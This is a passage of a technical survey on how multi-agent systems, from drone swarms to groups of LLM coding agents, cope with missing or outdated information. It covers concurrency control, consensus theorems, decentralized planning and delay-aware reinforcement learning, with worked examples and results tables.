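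Much of this resilience came from fixed rules in the surrounding software. When the researchers removed the handling of contrary evidence, or made commitments irreversible, no group recovered in any of the 40 settings. When old traces no longer expired, groups still recovered in 33 settings, but about four rounds later. The learned decisions also mattered, since groups using a hand-written rule within the same software recovered in only 14 settings.

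Anonymity makes agents interchangeable, but it also prevents them from remembering which neighbour has been unreliable. In the spatial tasks, a claim needs support from at least two channels before it counts as ready for commitment. Both channels may carry the same original report, so this safeguard can count one report twice, the same error that makes merged estimates too confident.

### The fact nobody planned for

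All these designs depend on someone deciding beforehand what each agent will need. Suppose the drones may forward only notes about survivors and about their own positions, and one drone sees water rising under the bridge. It can't forward that note, so the note stays in its queue until newer ones push it out. The agent planning the ambulance's route never receives a warning it could have used.

Transactive memory helps only if someone knows there is a question to ask. A planner who suspects a flood can contact the drone nearest the bridge. If the planner suspects nothing and the drone knows nothing about the ambulance, neither has a reason to contact the other. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the network of knowledge for a mission is probably best drawn up afterwards, once it is clear which facts mattered. A designer who reuses that network assumes the next mission will resemble the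 last.

The experiments hardly test this weakness. Iannoli and colleagues set their forwarding thresholds using ten preliminary runs, then tested them in clear, stable weather on a mission whose needs they knew. The contrary evidence in the Waggle experiments was unexpected, but the traces were designed to carry that kind of evidence. Zou and colleagues also tried the trained model on five kinds of problem absent from its training. It solved 61% of these problems, while a hand-written rule solved 55%, which shows that the local rule can be useful beyond its original tasks. Engineers still had to specify what each agent could observe and do in the new problems.

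Defenders of distributed awareness can answer that a common picture has the same weakness if its designers fixed what it can contain. A drone cannot mark a flood on a map that has symbols only for roads and trees. A free-text log, like the one Mao and colleagues built, avoids this restriction because any agent can record an unexpected finding. But another agent must still read the entry and recognise its importance, and agents sometimes fail to use facts they have received.

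Agents can also learn one another's goals. A drone that knows an ambulance must cross the bridge has a reason to report the water, even if its own job is to count survivors. On the frigate, most information passed through two officers, who were well placed to make such connections. But a group that relies on one or two members for this needs them to have time to read everything.

A designer could instead reserve a category for anything unusual and send those notes to everyone. If ten drones each sent one such note a minute, every drone would receive nine. At twelve seconds per note, each minute's notes would take 108 seconds to read, so the drones would fall behind. Even if each drone sent only one note every five minutes, reading them would take up 36% of each drone's time, so the designer would need a strict limit on what counts as unusual.

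## The case for treating outdated information as a data-consistency problem

An agent can receive exactly the facts it needs and still act on an outdated one, because a fact may change while the agent is deciding what to do. Database engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. In a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang and colleagues argue that many failures of LLM agents that look like poor coordination or communication are concurrency errors. In these errors, each agent acts correctly on what it has read, but the agents read and change shared state in an order that produces a wrong result.

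Agents that debate a question run much less risk, because each develops its own argument.

### Stale reads, lost updates and stale corrections

The main example in the paper involves two agents working on the same program:

1. Agent A reads utils.py, a file of helper functions, and finds a function named f_A.
2. A begins to write another file, main.py, which will use f_A. The model needs some time for this.
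3. Meanwhile, agent B reorganises utils.py and renames the function func_A.
4. A saves main.py, which still refers to f_A.
5. When someone runs the program, it stops with an error because utils.py no longer contains f_A.

This is a stale read, in which an agent acts on a copy that has become outdated. Neither agent reasoned badly. A message from B would have helped only if A had received it before saving main.py.

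In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function and saves the file. The other fixes a bug in a different function and then saves its copy, which still contains the slow version of the first function. The first agent's work disappears without an error message. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

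A stale correction occurs when agents work from messages. For example, agent A sends everyone a plan, and agent B notices a mistake and sends a correction. By the time the correction arrives, agent C has already started carrying out the original plan.

Long inference windows make all three errors more likely. Suppose another agent changes a file at random times, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that the file changes within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 0.005% for a tool call of 30 milliseconds and 18% for two minutes of inference. If five other agents each change the file that often, the chance over two minutes rises to 63%. A more capable model would reduce this risk only if it finished sooner or checked the file again.

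In Khan's tests with real models, agents produced output from outdated readings in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the type of task. Khan designed the two extreme tasks to produce very few and very many of these errors, so the figures do not show how common the problem is in practice.

### What counts as a correct result

Database engineers have a precise standard, called serializability, for agents that work at the same time. The result must be one the agents could have produced by working one after another, in some order. The broken program fails this test. If B had finished first, A would have read the new name, and if A had finished first, B would have found the call in main.py and could have changed it.

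*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a subtler failure on a live cluster, a group of computers that run a set of services. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software, and agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of the three, geo, with the same version as the original. The copy would later serve a small share of geo's users.

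Agent A listed the services before the copy existed. Agent B read geo's version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list, but the copy wasn't on the list, so it kept the bad version. Both agents reported success. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the good version, because either B would have copied a repaired service or A would have found the copy and repaired it as a fourth service.

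Designers often try to prevent conflicts by giving each agent its own files to change. That would not have helped here, because A and B never changed the same service and the error came from what they read.

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that should count as one step. Databases offer several isolation levels, which determine how much a transaction is protected from other agents' changes. At the read committed level, a transaction reads only finished changes, but a value may differ if the transaction reads it again. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads all data as it stood at one moment, and the database rejects its changes if another transaction has since changed the same items. The serializable level guarantees a result that could have come from running the transactions one at a time in some order.

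Snapshot isolation would have allowed the error on the cluster, because both agents read an earlier state and then changed different items, a problem known as write skew. Khan shows that LLM agents have the same problem, and that a system must also check that the values an agent read are still current when it writes.

### What protection costs when agents think for minutes

The oldest remedy is to lock an item while an agent is using it. Under two-phase locking, an agent locks everything it reads or changes and keeps the locks until its transaction ends. Agents may share a lock for reading, but an agent that wants to change an item must wait until no other agent has it locked. With these locks, B could not have renamed the function until A had saved main.py.

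Database transactions usually hold locks for milliseconds, but an LLM agent may hold them for minutes. It also tends to read many files it turns out not to need, and each one adds a lock. Two agents may then deadlock, each waiting for something the other has locked. Locking single functions instead of whole files can reduce waiting, but it gives the system more locks to track.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes what happened when Cursor, which makes programming software, let agents coordinate through a locked file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some forgot to release their locks, and others changed the file without locking it. Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports that more detailed instructions did not help. Ordinary software could handle the locks and prevent these mistakes,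 but the agents would still have to wait.

Optimistic control avoids the waiting. Agents work freely, and before saving an agent's work, the system checks whether anything that agent read has changed. It would find that utils.py was different, reject A's work and make A start again. Starting again is quick for a database, but an LLM agent may lose many minutes of work.

Lyu and colleagues compared two-phase locking and optimistic concurrency control on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same state. Two-phase locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and it averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic control ran at 0.93 times the speed of running them one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

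Khan found much lower overhead for optimistic control than Lyu and colleagues did. Snapshots combined with a check on what the agent had read added about 8% to token use on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking raised costs to at most 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Optimistic control probably added less overhead in Khan's study because the transactions were smaller. Each consists of one read, one generation and one write, so a rejection wastes little, whereas Lyu and colleagues treat an agent's entire task as a transaction. Small transactions take less work to repeat, but they do not protect a plan that depends on several of them.

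Snapshots also require a system that can keep old versions. That is easy for files, but nobody can keep a spare copy of a running cluster or of an outside company's booking service.

### Separate copies, merged later

Programmers normally avoid interfering with each other by working on separate copies of the code and merging their changes later with a tool such as Git. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) applies this method to LLM agents in a system called CAID. A manager agent works out which parts of the program depend on others and assigns tasks to "engineer" agents, each with its own working copy. Engineers test their work before submitting it, and the manager merges it into the main version. If two changes conflict, the engineer that submitted the later one must fetch the latest main version and resolve the conflict.

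Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent and with a group of agents that shared one copy of the code. In that group, the manager assigned the engineers separate files and told them not to interfere with each other. The tests were PaperBench, in which agents write code to reproduce a research paper, and Commit0-Lite, in which they write software libraries. All scores in the table are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

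| Test | One agent | Group with one shared copy | Group with isolated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On PaperBench, the group did worse than a single agent until its members had separate copies. This is good evidence that interference was a problem and that instructions alone did not prevent it. Isolation gives each agent a stable view and postpones conflicts until the merge, but it does not keep the agent's information up to date, because its copy falls further behind each time another agent's work enters the main version.

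A merge can also miss a conflict. In the utils.py example, A and B changed different files, so Git would combine their work without reporting a conflict. Someone has to run the merged program to find the broken call.

CAID achieved these gains at about twice the cost of one agent on PaperBench and four times the cost on Commit0-Lite, where it also took more than twice as long. Eight engineers did worse than four on Commit0-Lite. Results also depended on how the manager divided the work, and concurrency control cannot correct a poor division. On one library, two runs of CAID passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, and Geng and Neubig attribute the gap to whether the manager assigned a file that many others depended on.

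Cursor's agents also moved to separate copies. Lin's team first had one agent check and merge everything, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the group, because many agents rushed to fix the same small fault. The final system let some errors through for other agents to fix and saved about 1,000 changes an hour. Lin reports that the number of errors stayed small and steady, although a release would still need a final round of repairs. This is a company's account of its own system, without a controlled comparison, but it suggests that full serializability may not be worth the delay when errors are visible and easy to repair.

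### Undoing and repairing

A compensating transaction reverses an action that has already taken effect, for example by cancelling a hotel booking after the flight falls through. Lyu and colleagues use this method in CoAgent, software that stands between agents and the systems they change. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, CoAgent saves a copy so that it can restore the database. CoAgent cannot recall an email or a payment, so it delays such actions until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

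CoAgent also uses the model to judge whether a change matters. When one agent changes something another has read, CoAgent notifies the second agent, which can ignore the change or repair only the affected part of its work. In the cluster example, B would learn that geo now had a different version and correct that one setting in the trial copy.

Notifying every agent about every change can keep agents busy forever. Suppose two numbers, x and y, both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If they act together, both numbers become 4. Each agent is then notified that the other number has changed and recalculates, so the numbers become 2, then 1, and so on. CoAgent avoids this by ranking the agents before they start and notifying each agent only about changes made by higher-ranked agents. If the agent responsible for x ranks higher, it sets x to 4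 and stops, and the other agent corrects y to 2.

On the ten workloads, CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as agents working one at a time, used 1.15 times as many tokens and came within 5% of their correctness. Its guarantee of a serializable result depends on agents judging every notification correctly. DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, misjudged the relevance of a notification in 5% of trials.

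### Refreshing only the outdated copies

Sending every agent the latest version of everything is wasteful. If five agents each receive an 8,192-token document at each of 50 steps, they process 2,048,000 tokens, even if the document hardly changes. In *Token Coherence*, Parakhin (2026) reduces the number of tokens by adapting rules that computer processors use.

Each core of a processor keeps copies of data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Under a set of rules known as MESI, a core that changes a value causes the other copies to be marked invalid, but does not send out the new value. Another core fetches it only when it next needs it. The name comes from the four states a copy can have:

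- Modified: one core has changed its copy, and the main memory is out of date.
- Exclusive: one core has the only copy, which matches the main memory.
- Shared: several cores may have valid copies.
- Invalid: the copy is outdated, and the core must fetch a new one before using it.

Parakhin replaces cores with agents and the main memory with a central document store. An agent must obtain the exclusive right to a document before changing it. In the version Parakhin recommends for most uses, the store marks other agents' copies invalid once the new text is ready. An agent fetches the document again only when it next needs to read it and its copy is invalid.

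Parakhin proves that with n agents, S steps and W changes to each document, this method saves at least 1 − (n + W)/S of the tokens that sending everything at every step would use. For four agents, 40 steps and two changes, the minimum saving is 1 − 6/40 = 85%. With 20 changes, it is 40%. In simulations with about these numbers of changes, the average savings were 95% and 84%. They were higher than the minimums partly because an agent that misses several changes in a row needs to fetch only the latest version.

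These tests used no language model. The simulation chose at random which agents acted and which documents they used, then counted the tokens. Parakhin calls this the work's most significant limitation. The results also do not show that agents made fewer mistakes. Many agents already load documents only when they need them, so they would save less than the comparison suggests. In another simulation, where agents held only references to documents, the recommended version used 20 times as many tokens as one that kept every agent's copy up to date.

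Parakhin also claims that no agent can work from an outdated document for more than K steps. A program that checks every possible sequence of events found no violation for three agents, one document and K = 3. The claim is weaker than this result suggests, because Parakhin describes K as a number of steps in one place and a number of changes in another, and the formula subtracts a document's version number from an agent's step count, which does not measure staleness. Under the published rules, an agent could also break the formula's limit by reading its valid copy five times in a row, so the version that passed the check presumably had a restriction missing from the published one. Even a sound limit would apply only when an agent consulted its copy, and would not cover changes during an inference window.

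Parakhin did find one practical problem on real, slow computers. If an agent does not finish a change within 30 seconds, the store treats the agent as crashed, cancels the change and lets other agents edit the document. When the computers were heavily loaded, the store cancelled valid changes by agents that were only slow.

### What no protocol can guarantee

The difficulty of telling a slow agent from a crashed one underlies the FLP theorem, which Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985. Suppose that every message eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it may take, and that one computer may stop without warning. Then no deterministic method can guarantee that the remaining computers will always reach a common decision.

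The computers cannot determine whether a silent member has stopped or is still working. They may wait for it forever, but if they decide without it, it may still be working and have reached a different decision. Practical methods such as Raft, which databases use to agree on a sequence of changes, never allow two conflicting decisions but may make no progress while messages are very late. These methods use time limits to decide when to stop waiting. Choosing a limit is harder for LLM agents because their thinking time varies so much.

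Under the CAP theorem, a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability while its network is split into parts that cannot communicate. Consistency means that every reading returns the latest value, and availability means that every working computer answers every request. If the drone South is behind the ridge when someone asks it about the valley road, it can refuse to answer or give an answer that may be outdated. No database design removes this choice, although South can include the age of its information in the answer.

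*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a similar tension for LLM agents, which can wait until all of them have finished reasoning or answer sooner with less agreement. This tension does not follow from the theorem, because agents that can still communicate are free to wait.

According to the CALM theorem, agents can reach a consistent result without coordinating if and only if their task is monotone, meaning that new information can add to earlier conclusions but never overturn them. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) explains the theorem for LLM agents.

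For example, the drones can collect a list of obstacles without coordination, because each report only makes the list longer and the order of arrival does not matter. But before a drone can be certain that the road is clear, it has to hear from every other drone that might have seen an obstacle, since one more report could prove it wrong. The shared log that Mao and colleagues built can likewise collect findings without coordination, but claiming a task requires coordination because one agent's claim must exclude the others.

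Meiklejohn uses the theorem to explain why a shared notebook worked well for a group of travel-planning agents, which could add entries but not change them. The experiment he describes did not include an editable notebook, so it does not test this explanation. *Complete CALM* (2026) also points out that researchers developed CALM and CAP for particular classes of programs and systems, although people often cite them as general rules.

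Some data structures extend this freedom to editing. Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) merge changes so that every copy ends up the same, whatever order the changes arrive in. *CodeCRDT* (2025) applies them to agents that write code together. Yang and colleagues reply that identical copies can still be wrong. In their example, every agent could have the same program with a main.py that calls a function that no longer exists.

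### Consistent data can still be misunderstood

Critics can extend that reply to the whole approach. Suppose utils.py contains a function that returns a distance in miles. Agent A reads the current version, which nobody changes, but treats the result as kilometres. Every copy is up to date and the agents' work is serializable, but the program is wrong.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) supports comparing groups of LLM agents to networks of computers. However, it notes that theories of such networks usually assume clearly defined failures, whereas a language model's errors may be intermittent and concern meaning. The meaning of messages can also drift as agents pass them on, even if no single step contains an obvious error, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). A version number identifies the newest message but doesn't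 show whether the agent reading it has understood it.

Agreement among LLM agents can also be less stable than agreement among ordinary computers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) observes that LLM agents revise their answers as they read each other's reasoning. They may all give the same answer in one round and different answers in the next, so a system needs a rule for deciding when their agreement is firm enough to act on.

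Researchers disagree about how many failures concurrency explains. Yang and colleagues attribute many of the failures in two earlier studies, MAST and Silo-Bench, to stale reads and conflicting states, but Khan regards the misunderstandings in taxonomies such as MAST's as a different kind of failure. Khan thinks these taxonomies largely omit concurrency errors because current tests rarely make agents compete for shared state. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) examined 944 problems reported in 21 software projects and found that the most common causes were faults in workflow, tool integration and memory. Their study does not settle the question because any of these categories could include concurrency errors.

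Running the same agents on the same task one after another can help identify the cause of a failure. If the error disappears, concurrency probably contributed to it; otherwise, the agents have some other problem. Lyu and colleagues made a similar comparison using ten workloads. Agents that worked at the same time without coordination passed only 13% of trials, far fewer than when the same agents worked in turn. Lyu and colleagues chose these workloads because the agents would compete, so the result shows how much damage concurrency can do but not how often it does so.

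The failure on the cluster had both kinds of cause. Agent A's list was out of date when it made its repairs, which is a concurrency error. But A checked the cluster again before it finished, and this time the list included the trial copy, which A left alone because it decided the copy was not part of the incident.

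## The case for agents that predict what they have not been told

A database can stop agents from acting on outdated copies, but it contains nothing about events that no agent has reported yet. Advocates of prediction expect such gaps to remain, so they want each agent to fill them with estimates.

The best argument for prediction is that agents cannot avoid it. An agent that treats an old report as current predicts that nothing has changed since. Suppose North was flying at 10 metres a second when it last reported its position, and Middle has heard nothing for six seconds. If Middle treats the report as current, it places North 60 metres behind its likely position. Middle can make a better estimate from the same message by dead reckoning, which means multiplying North's speed by the elapsed time and moving its reported position forward by that distance.

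Agents can also predict one another's decisions. If Middle knows how South will respond to a blocked road, the two agents can coordinate without exchanging a message at that moment.

### One goal, separate observations

Researchers describe this situation as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A group of agents has one goal in a world that changes partly by chance, and each agent must choose its actions from its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the problem for m agents with these parts:

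- S is the set of states the world can be in, including a starting state.
- Each agent i has a set of possible actions, aⁱ.
- P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take those actions.
- R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the reward the whole group can expect for those actions.
- Ωⁱ is the set of observations that agent i can make.
- O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) is the probability that the agents make those observations after the move to s′.

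A local policy, δⁱ, gives agent i an action for every possible sequence of its own observations. The problem is to choose all the local policies together, before the task starts, to maximize the expected total reward over T steps.

The number of policies grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each make a yes-or-no observation at every step before choosing between two actions. Over three steps, an agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies for each agent and about 268 million pairs. Over five steps, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs.

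A single agent also has many policies, but it can condense everything it has seen into a belief, which gives a probability for each state of the world, and plan from that. With two agents, this belief is not enough, because North's best action also depends on what Middle will do, and Middle will act on observations that North has not seen.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that, for two or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. No method can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, n, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Exact methods for one agent need only exponential time.

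The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares of a large grid at random and shows each agent one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and they lose if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules, for example by clashing on neighbouring squares. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of winning only if they agreed on a valid tiling of the entire grid beforehand. The environment can pick two squares from a grid of over a million in just 40 steps, so even a task this short can require a plan that covers more than a million squares.

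Communication can improve the agents' results, but Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that it left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. They also identified some useful classes with efficient exact solutions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that if the task has no final step, no algorithm can solve every case. Engineers therefore look for special structure or accept approximate solutions.

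### Planning from what everyone will know later

One helpful structure is delayed sharing, which Hans Witsenhausen studied in 1971. Every agent learns the others' observations exactly k steps late. At time t, all agents therefore have the same record up to time t − k, which is their common information. Each agent's private information is what it has observed since then.

Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis showed how to use the information that all the agents share. They imagine a coordinator that has only this common information. The coordinator chooses a rule for each agent rather than an action, because the right actions depend on private observations. The rule γⁱ gives an action for each possible value of agent i's private information: aⁱ = γⁱ(private information of i). The coordinator is a single decision-maker with partial information, so methods for one agent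 apply to it.

No such coordinator has to exist. All the agents have the common information and follow the same procedure, so each can work out the whole set of rules and apply its own. The three researchers later extended the idea to other kinds of partial sharing in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012).

A small example shows how this works for k = 1. Two roads lead out of the valley, and flood water keeps covering and uncovering them. A drone called North watches one road, and a drone called South watches the other. Each minute, each drone sees whether its own road is open and learns what the other drone saw a minute ago. Each road independently has an 80% chance of staying as it was from one minute to the next. An ambulance arrives every minute, and each drone may call it or stay silent. The ambulance gets through only if exactly one drone calls and that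 drone's road is open.

The coordinator could let one drone call whenever its road is open and keep the other silent, or let both call whenever their roads are open. The table shows the chance that the ambulance gets through under each policy.

| Roads open a minute ago | One drone may call | Both drones may call |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 32% |
| One | 80%, if its drone may call | 68% |
| Neither | 20% | 32% |

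The best rule depends on the common information. If at least one road was open, only one drone should have permission to call, and if both were open, the drones need a standing agreement on which one. If neither road was open, both drones should have permission, because they are unlikely to call at once.

The four combinations of open and closed roads are equally common, so the best rules get (80 + 80 + 80 + 32)/4 = 68% of ambulances through. With instant sharing, an ambulance would get through whenever at least one road was open, which is 75% of the time. Without sharing, the drones could get only 50% through. Minute-old reports therefore give most of the benefit of instant ones.

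Longer delays make planning harder because the rules must cover more private observations. In this example, each drone has 4 possible rules for a delay of one minute but 65,536 for a delay of four, which makes over four billion possible pairs of rules. Witsenhausen had proposed a shortcut in which agents replace their common history with a belief about the state of the world k steps ago, where k is the delay. Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand showed in 1978 that this works for k = 1 but can fail for longer delays, when the plan must also account for what each agent may have seen since.

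The method also requires every report to arrive by a known time. Halpern and Moses proved that messages cannot otherwise create common knowledge. If delays vary but never exceed five steps, agents can treat a report as common knowledge only five steps after it is sent.

### Deciding which late messages are worth having

Exact planning is too slow for most groups of robots, so engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn more reward. During training, a component called a critic estimates the reward that will follow an action, and it can use information about the simulated world that the agents will not have later. After training, each agent acts without the critic, using only what it has observed and received.

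Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, use such training to teach agents which late messages to request. Their system, CDCMA, gives each message a score:

c = Vᵍ − λVᶜ

The communication gain, Vᵍ, is the estimated future reward with the late message minus the estimated future reward with no message. The delay cost, Vᶜ, measures how much the agent's preferences among actions after the late message differ from those an up-to-date message would produce. λ is the weight given to this cost.

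Suppose an up-to-date message would make a drone turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If one late message gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is about 0.37. With a gain of 0.3 and λ = 1, the first late message scores 0.26 and the second −0.07, so the drone should request only the first.

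An agent cannot calculate this score during the task, since it doesn't have the up-to-date message. It learns to predict the score instead:

1. The agent predicts a score for each teammate from its own observation and the messages it already has, and requests a message from those with positive scores.
2. Each of those teammates predicts its own next few observations. It estimates what the others will do, works out how its view will change, and repeats this for each further step. Its message summarises both its past and this expected future.
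3. When messages arrive, the agent gives more weight to those that suit its present situation and had high scores when it requested them.

Agents did worse in a StarCraft battle when Gao and colleagues removed the delay cost by setting λ to zero. The delay cost could be seen as redundant, because the gain already compares the late message with having no message, so a message with a positive gain should be worth using even if a newer one would have been better. The delay cost may still help because the learned estimates of gain are sometimes too high.

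Gao and colleagues tested CDCMA against seven other methods with random delays of one to five steps. Agents spread out to cover landmarks in Cooperative Navigation and chase a target in Predator Prey. They cannot see their teammates in either task. Rewards closer to zero are better in both. The other two tasks are battles in the video game StarCraft. The table compares CDCMA with the best other method for the easiest and hardest patterns of delay.

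| Task | CDCMA, easiest | Best other, easiest | CDCMA, hardest | Best other, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation, reward | −1.70 | −2.08 | −1.89 | −2.53 |
| Predator Prey, reward | −0.93 | −1.10 | −0.97 | −1.66 |
| StarCraft, 3 units against 4, wins | 87.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 49.2% |
| StarCraft, 11 units against 1, wins | 92.2% | 66.4% | 73.4% | 44.5% |

The figures average four training runs. Most of the rival methods assume that messages arrive instantly, and Gao and colleagues ran DACOM, one of the two designed for delay, without the part that decides how long to wait. The comparison is therefore better evidence that preparing for delay helps than of which way of preparing works best. When Gao and colleagues removed parts of their own method one at a time in Cooperative Navigation, removing the predicted future from the messages had the largest effect.

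### Reconstructing the present

Delay can also affect what an agent observes. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that know their own current state but see each teammate and opponent as it was some steps ago, with a different delay for each. North might see Middle's position from one second ago and South's from four seconds ago, two positions that may never have occurred at the same time.

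One proposed remedy is a neural network that estimates what the agent would see without delay. The network receives recent observations, the agent's own recent actions and the age of each part of the observation. One version, Flash, estimates the present in one step. The other, Echo, advances each part of the observation one time step at a time, using each estimate to make the next. Echo handles larger and unfamiliar delays better but is slower, taking about 0.02 seconds in one test compared with 0.004 for Flash.

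Agents trained on poor reconstructions may never learn to play well, so Fu and colleagues also changed the training. They give the critic the true state. In the harder tasks, agents can start with true observations and gradually switch to reconstructed ones. An agent trained with short delays can also serve as a teacher.

The next table shows how often two groups of agents won three StarCraft battles, with delays given in steps. One group trained without delay, and the other used Echo, with past observations and a teacher.

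| Battle and method | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 5, trained without delay | 99.7% | 64.6% | 26.6% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 against 5, Echo | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| 5 against 6, trained without delay | 84.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 against 6, Echo | 86.3% | 85.2% | 79.9% | 65.2% | 51.8% |
| 6 against 8, trained without delay | 92.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
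| 6 against 8, Echo | 94.1% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 19.5% | 6.2% |

In a simpler game of tag, a 12-step delay cut the score from 213 to 66 for agents trained without delay. With Echo, the score fell only from 210 to 161.

Agents that have never experienced delay are easy to outperform, however. In the battle of 3 against 5, agents that switched gradually from true to delayed observations, with no reconstruction, won 88.4% of games at a delay of eight steps, compared with 80.0% for Echo. Reconstruction helped far more in the hardest battle, where Echo won 57.6% of games at a delay of four steps and the best method without reconstruction won 12.7%. Practice with late information may be enough for an easy task, but a harder one can require agents to estimate the present state.

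### Standing in for silent neighbours

If a link fails completely, an agent receives no message, not even a late one it could correct. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) trains drones to estimate what they would have heard. At each step, every drone broadcasts a compact code for its map and another for its task, and averages the messages it receives. A drone that hears from nobody uses a neural network to predict this average, rather than each neighbour's position, from its memory and current observation.

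The drone uses the predicted message to choose its movements but never to update its map. A wrong prediction may send it to the wrong place but cannot make it mark unexplored ground as explored.

In simulation, three drones explored a grid of 50 by 50 squares, and each drone could see only two squares around it. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Area covered | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
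| All links always working | 92.4% | 10.3 |
| Failing links, with prediction | 91.0% | 8.7 |
| Failing links, without memory | 81.9% | 41.5 |
| Failing links, zeros instead of a prediction | 70.3% | 54.9 |
| No links at any time | 83.4% | 31.9 |

Drones that replaced a missing message with zeros did worse than drones with no communication links. They apparently treated the zeros as a real message, so software needs to distinguish a missing message from one that contains zeros.

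Coverage stayed between 90.9% and 92.6% as the rate of sudden link failures rose from 0 to 50%. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because a drone predicts only when it hears from neither neighbour, and a 50% failure rate cuts off both neighbours only a quarter of the time if failures are independent. Distance and fading also cut some links in the simulation, but Karakasis and Saad give no results by length of outage. Their experiment therefore supports using prediction during intermittent losses but does not show how long a drone can rely on it.

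### Thinking, interrupting and waiting

An LLM agent normally takes in nothing new during an inference window. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) presents AsyncLLM, which lets new information reach a model while it reasons. A language model stores the intermediate results of processing a text to avoid repeating the work. AsyncLLM divides this store into blocks and runs several copies of the model at once. Each copy writes to its own block and can use the others' blocks as they grow. For example, one copy can check incoming video for important events while another reasons with what the first has found.

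In one test, agents looked for faults such as memory leaks in a stream of system logs. An ordinary agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, read the entire stream and got 21 of 34 cases right. With AsyncLLM, the same model got 19 right, but it answered after an average of 55% of the events and needed less than half as many computation steps. Before the researchers told the model to ignore unrelated problems and keep its reasoning short, it fell behind the logs and got fewer than 10% right.

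AsyncLLM lets an agent use a correction sooner after it arrives, but it does not predict corrections that have not arrived and cannot undo actions already taken. When Yakushev and colleagues replaced a misleading image with the correct one during reasoning, later replacements led to lower accuracy, partly because the agent had sometimes already answered.

An agent can also predict how long its own thinking will take. In a small simulation in *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an agent facing a deadline chose among five levels of thought, with higher levels giving better answers but taking longer. An agent trained as if thinking took no time chose the slowest level in 93.6% of runs, missed the deadline in 79.0% and succeeded in 16.1%. An agent trained to account for that time chose the slowest level in 21.2% of runs, missed no deadlines and succeeded in 46.7%. In another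 simulation, a patrol that could interrupt its routine dealt with 90.9% of alarms, while one that had to finish each job first dealt with 51.5%.

Some delays come from the task itself, such as the time a cluster takes to restart a service. An agent that checks constantly fills its context window with useless replies, but one that waits too long wastes time. In *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four language models chose how long to sleep before checking three simulated tasks, which took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. After each attempt, the model learned how many checks it had made and how long it had taken. She and colleagues scored each attempt as follows, with lower scores being better:

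score = number of checks × e^((time confirmed − time finished)/time finished)

For a task that finishes after 40 seconds, one check at 50 seconds scores 1.28. Checks at 30 and 42 seconds score 2.10, even though the agent learns the result sooner.

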